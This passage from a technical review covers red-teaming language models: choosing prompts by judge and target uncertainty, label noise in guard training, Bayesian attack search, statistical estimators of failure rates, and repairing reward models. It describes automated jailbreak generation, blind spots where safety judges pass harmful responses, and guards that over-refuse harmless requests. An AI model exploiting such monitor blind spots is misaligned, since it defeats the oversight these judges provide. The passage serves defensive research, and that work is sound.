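| Verdicts only, one dataset | 74.32 | 73.61 | 78.89 |
| Verdicts only, four datasets | 74.71 | 72.74 | 67.48 |
| Reasoning and verdicts | 81.01 | 81.94 | 83.34 |
| Plus hard examples from the guard itself | 81.53 | 82.15 | 83.59 |
| Plus hard examples from all four guards | 81.98 | 82.61 | 84.04 |

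Most of the improvement came from the reasoning, which added 4.5 to 8.3 points to the better of the two verdict-only versions. The full set of hard examples added another 0.7 to 1.0 points. The gain was slightly larger, 0.9 to 1.5 points, on harmful responses, the task closest to judging a red team's results. On harmful prompts, the smallest guard got worse by 1.4 points.

These modest gains can't all be attributed to the selection rule, because the hard-example stage also introduced DPO. The ablation has no version that trains further on randomly chosen examples or gives every hard example the same weight.

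### Oversampling and reinforcement learning

In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) tried a simpler way to use difficult examples. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama guard to reason, then ran it four times on each example in WildGuardMix, one of the datasets used for GuardReasoner. The guard was right all four times on 85% of the examples. They classed the examples it got right two or three times as difficult and added extra copies of them to the training set for a second round of fine-tuning.

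They describe the gain as 0.5%. The average F1 score rose from 0.841 to 0.848 on safety benchmarks and fell from 0.878 to 0.875 on tests with unfamiliar policies. When they trained guards on different random sets of 5,000 examples, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.005, so a rise of 0.007 is barely larger than the effect of drawing a different sample. They also don't report a second round with extra copies of random examples, and such a round could have produced some of the gain by itself.

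Reinforcement learning on the difficult examples made the guard worse. In the best of many runs with GRPO, the score rose by 1% on one benchmark for responses but fell by 1% to 2% on every other task and by 1.1% overall. A lack of mixed groups probably doesn't explain the drop, since Sreedhar and colleagues had selected examples for their mixed verdicts. They suggest that a guard trained on a strong teacher's reasoning is hard to improve further. Wrong labels may also have contributed, because GRPO rewards whichever verdict matches the label. The researchers didn't try DPO, so their result doesn't contradict GuardReasoner's.

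A selection rule also had little room to improve on random choice, because a guard trained on 5,000 random examples scored 0.842, as good as one trained on the full dataset. With 500 random examples, the average score was 0.746 after ordinary training, although 50 passes over a set of 500 raised it to 0.828. Choosing examples well could matter more when there are so few, but Sreedhar and colleagues report no test of selection at that size.

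### Wrong labels and unlearnable cases

GuardReasoner gives extra weight to examples that the judge usually gets wrong, while Sreedhar and colleagues leave out an example if the judge was right fewer than two times in four. They present their method as a way to separate difficult examples from mislabeled ones.

Suppose an easy example has the wrong label, and the judge gives the correct verdict 95% of the time. Each verdict then matches the label only 5% of the time. GuardReasoner's rule keeps an example if four runs produce at least one verdict that matches the label and one that doesn't, so it would keep 18.5% of such examples, most of them with the highest weight. The stricter rule, which requires two or three matching verdicts, would keep only 1.4%. But it would also discard correctly labelled examples that the judge gets right once in four tries, and the judge may learn the most from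 those.

The written reasoning doesn't protect against this problem. Both studies gave the label to the model that wrote the reasoning, so the model would tend to argue for the wrong verdict when an example was mislabelled.

Wrong labels also affected the GuardReasoner benchmarks. Liu and colleagues had three people relabel a sample of the test items on which GuardReasoner disagreed with the original labels. After the corrections, the 8B guard's average F1 score on harmful prompts rose from 81.09 to 89.92, while Llama Guard 3's rose only from 68.47 to 69.37. The comparison favours GuardReasoner, because people rechecked only its apparent errors and could read its explanations while relabelling. But it suggests that many of the cases that looked hardest for the guard were mislabelled.

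Markov and colleagues looked for wrong labels before training. They split the training set in two, trained a classifier on each half and used it to score the other half. They flagged every example on which the classifier disagreed with the label and audited a random sample of them. If more than 30% of the audited labels were wrong, people relabelled all the flagged examples.

Some examples have correct labels that experts agree on, but the judge being trained still cannot learn them. Uncertainty sampling can keep collecting these examples, just as it collects ambiguous ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports a likely case. Its classifiers, which screen for chemical-weapons information, wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general knowledge test but 26.05% of those in a much harder science test. Larger classifiers generally made fewer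 of these errors while blocking the same share of attacks. The researchers conclude that the errors mainly reflect the classifier's limited ability. If so, a larger judge would help more than extra labels for the small one.

### Attacks and harmless lookalikes

Sharma and colleagues trained their guards on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. They also had a language model invent new attacks, and found that adding these to the training data improved the performance of the guards in a public bug-bounty programme.

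They left the attacks out of a later system. In preliminary tests, many of the supposedly benign examples from automated red teaming were too similar to the forbidden content, which made the training data noisier. Uncertainty sampling selects examples close to the boundary, and here such examples did harm because their labels were doubtful.

The first bug-bounty guard also refused far too many harmless requests, but the attack data was probably not the only cause. An improved version trained with automated attacks was equally robust and refused less often.

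Robustness rose by more than 40% when Sharma and colleagues added synthetic examples that were close to the forbidden topic but clearly harmless, drawn from a list of permitted topics such as common medications and school chemistry. Harmless examples help the guard block attacks because the researchers set its threshold by how often it flags harmless requests. If those requests get lower scores, the team can lower the threshold and catch more attacks without adding false alarms.

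In preliminary experiments, they also identified harmless topics that an earlier version of the guard tended to block, added them to the constitution and retrained the guard, which reduced false positives. This method selects topics by the guard's errors instead of its uncertainty, so it can correct a guard that blocks harmless requests with complete confidence.

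## Using both signals and finding what both miss

A red team that samples several rollouts per prompt and judges them all can measure both uncertainties, so it doesn't have to choose between them. The target's uncertainty shows which prompts are useful for training, and the judge's shows which verdicts a person should check first. Together, the two signals divide the pool into four groups.

| | Judge sure | Judge unsure |
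|---|---|---|
| **Target unsure** | The target refuses half the time and otherwise gives plain instructions for a crime. Train the target. | The target refuses half the time and otherwise writes a thriller scene with vague weapons advice. Get a human label, then train the target. |
| **Target sure** | The target refuses every time, and the judge scores every refusal near 0. Audit a few at random. | The target writes the same sort of vague scene every time. Send it to a human, then retrain the judge or clarify the policy. |

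This scheme is inferred from separate findings about judges and targets, not from a trial. When the judge and the target are both unsure about an example, it has to be labeled before the target trains on it, because a wrong verdict would teach the target the wrong behavior. The label may also show that the request was harmless, in which case the target should learn to answer it.

A team also has to choose a threshold for calling the target "sure". With eight rollouts, it could call the target unsure if at least one response differs from the rest, but the "sure" group will still include some prompts whose failures are too rare to appear in eight rollouts.

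### A thousand prompts and a hundred labels

Suppose a team has 1,000 prompts, eight rollouts for each and enough money for 100 human labels. The judge's verdict on a prompt is its verdict on the highest-scoring response. To label a prompt, an expert reads only that response, and we assume this is enough to tell whether the prompt draws out harmful responses. The numbers below are invented.

| Target | Judge | Prompts | Truly harmful | Wrong verdicts |
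|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Sure | 120 | 114 | 6 |
| Unsure | Unsure | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Sure | Unsure | 160 | 80 | 80 |
| Sure | Sure | 680 | 34 | 14 |

The team plans to train the target on the 160 prompts that had mixed rollouts. If the team relies on the judge for all of them, it will train on wrong verdicts for 26 prompts.

Selecting by the judge's uncertainty spreads the labels over the 200 prompts with doubtful verdicts, while selecting by the target's uncertainty spreads them over the 160 mixed prompts. A two-stage rule first picks out the mixed prompts, then labels all 40 of those on which the judge is unsure. The team uses 40 of the remaining 60 labels on other doubtful verdicts and 20 on a random audit of the 800 prompts on which the judge is sure.

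| Selection rule | Wrong verdicts left in the target's training set | Judge errors corrected in the whole pool |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 26 | 0 |
| Judge's uncertainty | 16 | 50 |
| Target's uncertainty | about 10 | about 16 |
| Two-stage | about 6 | about 40 |

The two-stage rule produces the cleanest training set for the target. Selecting by the target's uncertainty alone uses 75 labels on prompts where the judge is sure, and 71 of those labels confirm the judge's verdict. Selecting by the judge's uncertainty alone uses 80 labels on prompts that won't be in the target's training set. But selecting by the judge's uncertainty corrects the most judge errors, so it would be the better choice for a team that only wants to retrain the judge.

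This ranking depends on the judge usually being right when it is sure. In the example, the judge is wrong on about 5% of the mixed prompts where it is sure. If that error rate rose above about 10%, selecting by the target's uncertainty alone would leave fewer errors than the two-stage rule, unless the two-stage team moved some of its other 60 labels to those prompts. The team can't know the error rate without checking some of the judge's confident verdicts.

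### Sure and wrong

The 34 harmful prompts in the last group are the worst in the pool, because the target gives a harmful answer all eight times. Ranking by either the judge's or the target's uncertainty puts them at the bottom. Looking for prompts that split a panel of judges can miss such failures too, and would have missed nine of the 48 successful attacks in Wan and colleagues' pool.

Suppose the judge flags every response to 20 of the prompts. Sorting the pool by harmful rate instead of uncertainty puts these at the top, so they are easy to find without using any labels. GRPO can't learn from them, but the team can fine-tune the target on safe responses from another source.

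The judge passes every response to the other 14. Their estimated harmful rate is zero, so they look the same as the 646 prompts that the target handles safely. An audit of 20 random prompts from the 800 where the judge's uncertainty is low has about a 30% chance of including at least one of the 14. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 150 labels.

A judge can miss an entire category of harm if it was never trained to recognise it. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, point out that datasets for training safety classifiers contain few examples of malware generation or data theft by AI agents. They expect red teams that rely on such classifiers to be poor at detecting these failures. In their system, people list the harmful goals in advance, and a language model writes a scoring guide for each one. This extends the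 search to any harm that people think to list, and a random audit can also find harms they missed.

### Random audits and selection weights

Random audits also let a team estimate the whole pool's failure rate from a selected sample. In the two-stage example, the experts would typically find harm in 20 of the 40 prompts on which both models were unsure, 20 of the 40 on which only the judge was unsure, and about 4 of the 20 audited prompts. That is about 44 harmful prompts out of 100, but the true rate in the pool is 24.8%.

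The remedy is to weight each labelled prompt by one divided by π, its probability of selection. The team labelled all 40 prompts in one group, a quarter of the 160 in another and a fortieth of the remaining 800, so the weights are 1, 4 and 40:

estimated rate = (20 × 1 + 20 × 4 + 4 × 40) / 1,000 = 26%

This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. It is unbiased as long as every prompt had some chance of selection, meaning that its average over repeated samples would equal the true rate. Without the audit, 800 prompts would have had no chance of selection, and no weighting could have corrected for their omission.

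Any single estimate can still be far off. If the audit had found five harmful prompts instead of four, the result would have been 30%. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) reduces this variation by adding the same weights to the earlier correction for a judge's errors:

estimated rate = average of v over the pool + (1/N) × Σ (h − v)/π

The sum is over the labelled prompts in the pool of N, where v is the judge's verdict and h is the expert's. The judge flags 24.0% of the invented pool, and an audited prompt now changes the estimate only if the judge was wrong about it. The standard error falls from about 7 percentage points to 3.2. A simple random sample of 100 labels with the same correction would have a standard error of 3.3 points, so in this example selection doesn't make the estimate worse. But the random sample would leave about 23 wrong verdicts in the target's training set instead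 of 6.

Small selection probabilities are dangerous when the judge is overconfident. Suppose a team gives a prompt a 0.1% chance of selection because the judge seems certain about it. If the prompt is selected and the judge is wrong, that one label shifts the estimate by 100 percentage points. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) shows the problem with survey data on a presidential candidate's approval. The predictive model was trained on a small dataset, so its uncertainty scores were poor, and selecting people by those scores gave noisier estimates than selecting them at random.

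Li and colleagues' solution is to mix random selection with selection by uncertainty. With 100 labels for 1,000 prompts, random selection gives each prompt a 10% chance of being labeled. An equal mix raises the chance for a prompt that had only 0.1% under uncertainty selection to about 5%, and the same judge error then shifts the estimate by only 2 points. They choose the mix by estimating how well the uncertainty scores predict errors, and they prove that if this estimate is accurate, the result is no worse than random selection in large samples.

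Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, avoid extreme weights by sampling from groups. A small stand-in model answers each test question ten times, and the researchers group the questions by how much its answers vary. They put questions with no variation in a group of their own. Each group then receives labels in proportion to:

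group size × (√(a(1 − a)) + 0.75)

Here a is the average share of the stand-in's answers that match its most common answer. The square root is never more than 0.5, so the most uncertain group gets labels at no more than about 1.7 times (1.25/0.75) the rate of a group with no uncertainty. This favors uncertain cases much less strongly than spending the whole budget on the most uncertain ones.

The method needed 22.9% fewer labels on average than random selection to reach the same precision. Two versions that weighted each question separately did no better than random selection on any of the four benchmarks. Liu and colleagues attribute this to cases where the stand-in was confident and the tested model wasn't. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) reported better results with separate weights and a stand-in that took little compute, though one model did poorly on one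 dataset. That paper used classification tasks, while Liu and colleagues' models wrote out their answers. Neither study estimated how often a model gives harmful responses.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes how Pinterest uses selection weights in its daily estimate of how much content breaks its rules. Scores from its enforcement models affect which posts are sampled, but they aren't used as labels, and a post with a low score can still be sampled. A language model labels the sampled posts, with ongoing checks on its quality. The weights correct only for how the posts were selected, so any labeling mistakes remain in the estimate.

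### The tester's uncertainty

Measuring either the judge's uncertainty or the target's requires a response from the target. Before anyone has tried a prompt, the tester is also uncertain whether it will work. Suppose a target answers a certain harmful request every time and the judge always flags the answer. Neither model is uncertain, but a red team that has never tried anything similar does not know what will happen. One attempt removes most of the team's uncertainty, whereas a target's refusal uncertainty remains however many rollouts the team samples.

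*Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses this uncertainty to choose prompts. The method, Bayesian red teaming, starts by sending random prompts from a large pool to the target. A classifier scores each response from −1 to 1, and any score above 0 counts as a success. The researchers then fit a surrogate model, a statistical model that takes little compute and predicts the scores of untried prompts from the scores of similar ones. This model is a Gaussian process, which gives each prediction a mean and a standard deviation. The standard deviation is larger for prompts unlike any they have tried.

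The next prompts to try are those with the highest expected improvement:

expected improvement = average of max(f − f⁺, 0)

Here f is the unknown score of the new prompt, f⁺ is a reference score based on the results so far, and the average is over the surrogate's predictions. Lee and colleagues also subtract a penalty for prompts that resemble earlier successes. Without that penalty, f⁺ is 0 once any attack has succeeded. Suppose the surrogate predicts a score of 0.1 for one prompt, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and −0.1 for another, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The first has a 98% chance of success and an expected improvement of 0.10. The second has a 42% chance but an expected improvement of 0.15, so the method tries it first. After each batch, Lee and colleagues refit the surrogate and choose again.

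They tested the method on BlenderBot-3B, an older chatbot, with 20,000 attempts per pool. On a pool of a million machine-written messages, 10.3% of the messages the method chose succeeded, compared with 0.8% of random ones. However, simply choosing the messages that the classifier itself rated most offensive gave a success rate of 7.8%, and giving the surrogate those ratings as well raised its rate to 12.4%. On a pool of messages that people had written to provoke chatbots, the two approaches were nearly tied, at 57.2% and 57.5%. These comparisons test the method as a whole, so they don't show how much the uncertainty adds to the surrogate's predictions.

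*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to a current kind of model, building its surrogate partly from other models' results on earlier tests. It keeps the inputs on which the target seems likely enough to fail, then tries those for which the surrogate's predictions are least certain. With 100 tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash, 48% of the selected general-reasoning questions exposed a failure, compared with 17.3% of random ones. For school mathematics, the figures were 30% and 7%. The researchers didn't run this search on jailbreaks. They also found that using results from dissimilar models could multiply the error in their performance estimates by up to 100, so reusing an old target's results on a new one could be risky if the two differ too much.

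A surrogate can lead a team to attacks that always succeed, which the team wouldn't select using the judge's uncertainty or the target's. But because the surrogate learns to predict the judge's scores, it can't help the team find harmful responses that the judge marks as safe. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier can produce false successes, and suggest having people score some responses instead.

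### Repairing the reward model first

A judge's blind spots do more harm when the judge also trains the target. In *ARES* (2026), Liang, Ma and colleagues search for cases in which the target and its reward model both fail. During reinforcement learning, the target learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives one of the target's harmful answers a high score, training will encourage that answer.

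The search doesn't measure either model's uncertainty. An attacker model combines a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic into a prompt, and also writes one harmful and one safe response to it. The target responds to the prompt, and a separate language model acts as judge, scoring the response from 0 for safe to 5 for extremely harmful. Comparing the judge's scores with the reward model's sorts the failures into three types:

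- **Reward model only:** it scores the attacker's harmful example highly, but the target doesn't produce such a response itself.
- **Target only:** the target responds harmfully, and the reward model gives a low score.
- **Both:** the target responds harmfully, and the reward model gives a high score.

After 500 rounds of random combinations, the search starts to favour the ingredients that have worked. Each success changes an ingredient's weight as follows, up to a cap of 0.15:

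new weight = old weight × (1 + 0.2 × harm score/5 + 0.2 × min(reward/40, 1))

A response with the maximum harm score raises the weight by 20% if its reward is 0 and by 40% if its reward is 40 or more. The search therefore moves towards failures that the reward model would reinforce.

The researchers first train the reward model to prefer the safe response in every case that fooled it, then use the repaired reward model to train the target on the prompts it failed. Both steps include ordinary helpfulness data and examples meant to prevent over-refusal. The target was Qwen3-1.7B, and the reward model had 4 billion parameters. The table shows the share of safe responses on two sets of attacks and the share of harmless requests refused.

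| Training | StrongREJECT, safe | HarmBench, safe | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 79% | 75% | 7% |
| Both models, 10,800 general safety examples | 94% | 88% | 9% |
| Target only, 3,000 prompts from ARES | 94% | 86% | 9% |
| Both models, 4,000 examples from ARES | 97% | 95% | 10% |

Repairing only the target, using the original reward model, still raised the HarmBench score by 11 points, so Liang and colleagues go too far in arguing that this would preserve the shared failures. Repairing both models raised the score by 20 points, but with more data. In a smaller run, repairing both with only 2,000 examples reached 91%, still 5 points above repairing the target alone with 3,000 prompts, so repairing the reward model probably did help. The repair also improved the reward model's performance on new material, raising its accuracy on one set of adversarial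 test questions from 78.7% to 94.8%. The researchers didn't test repairing the target first, so the case for starting with the reward model rests on the argument that a better reward model gives the target better training.

In one ablation, the search kept choosing ingredients at random, and the finished target scored 88% on HarmBench instead of 95%. In the other, the researchers left out the over-refusal data. The target's StrongREJECT score rose to 99%, but it refused 19% of harmless requests instead of 10%.

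A second search found failures in 4.3% of attempts, down from 63.5% before the repair. Liang and colleagues describe many of the remaining failures as ambiguous cases, which a team should send to people. They also say that using a judge for the search and a separate reward model for training avoids circularity. But a language-model judge with the same scoring instructions as the search judge also graded the safety results, so any harm it overlooks would be missing from both the training data and the final score. Three security researchers reviewed 100 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with every "safe" verdict and 96% of the "unsafe" ones. With so few cases, this check could miss a judge that passes 3% or more of harmful responses as safe.

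### Rollouts, judge calls and labels

Human labels account for most of the cost of the 1,000-prompt example. Suppose a rollout costs one cent, a judge call costs a fifth of a cent, and a label costs $50 as in the earlier example with oncologists. The 8,000 rollouts then cost $80, the judge calls $16, and the 100 labels $5,000. Measuring both uncertainties adds about 2% to the cost of the labels.

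With 100,000 prompts, the rollouts cost $8,000, more than the labels. Rollouts also cost more than labels with only 1,000 prompts if the target is an agent and each attempt costs a dollar. Stopping as soon as a prompt has produced both a refusal and a compliant response saves only about 10% of the rollouts. A prompt that splits the target evenly needs about three rollouts instead of eight, but 840 of the 1,000 prompts never produce both responses and use all eight.

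A surrogate saves far more rollouts, because most prompts never reach the target. Lee and colleagues made 20,000 attempts on a pool of a million prompts, while eight rollouts for each prompt would have taken 8 million. But the team doesn't learn how evenly the target's responses split on any given prompt. It could use the surrogate to find promising prompts and then run repeated rollouts only on those.

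At the prices above, running a second judge on all 8,000 responses costs another $16, compared with $1,000 for the 20 audit labels. The second judge may catch some of the 14 harmful prompts that the first judge passed, but it can't replace the audit because judges share many errors.

Computing costs can be low for small models. *ARES* took about 13 hours on eight A100 chips, or 104 chip-hours, with 72 for the search and 32 for the repairs. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost $208, about the price of four expert labels.
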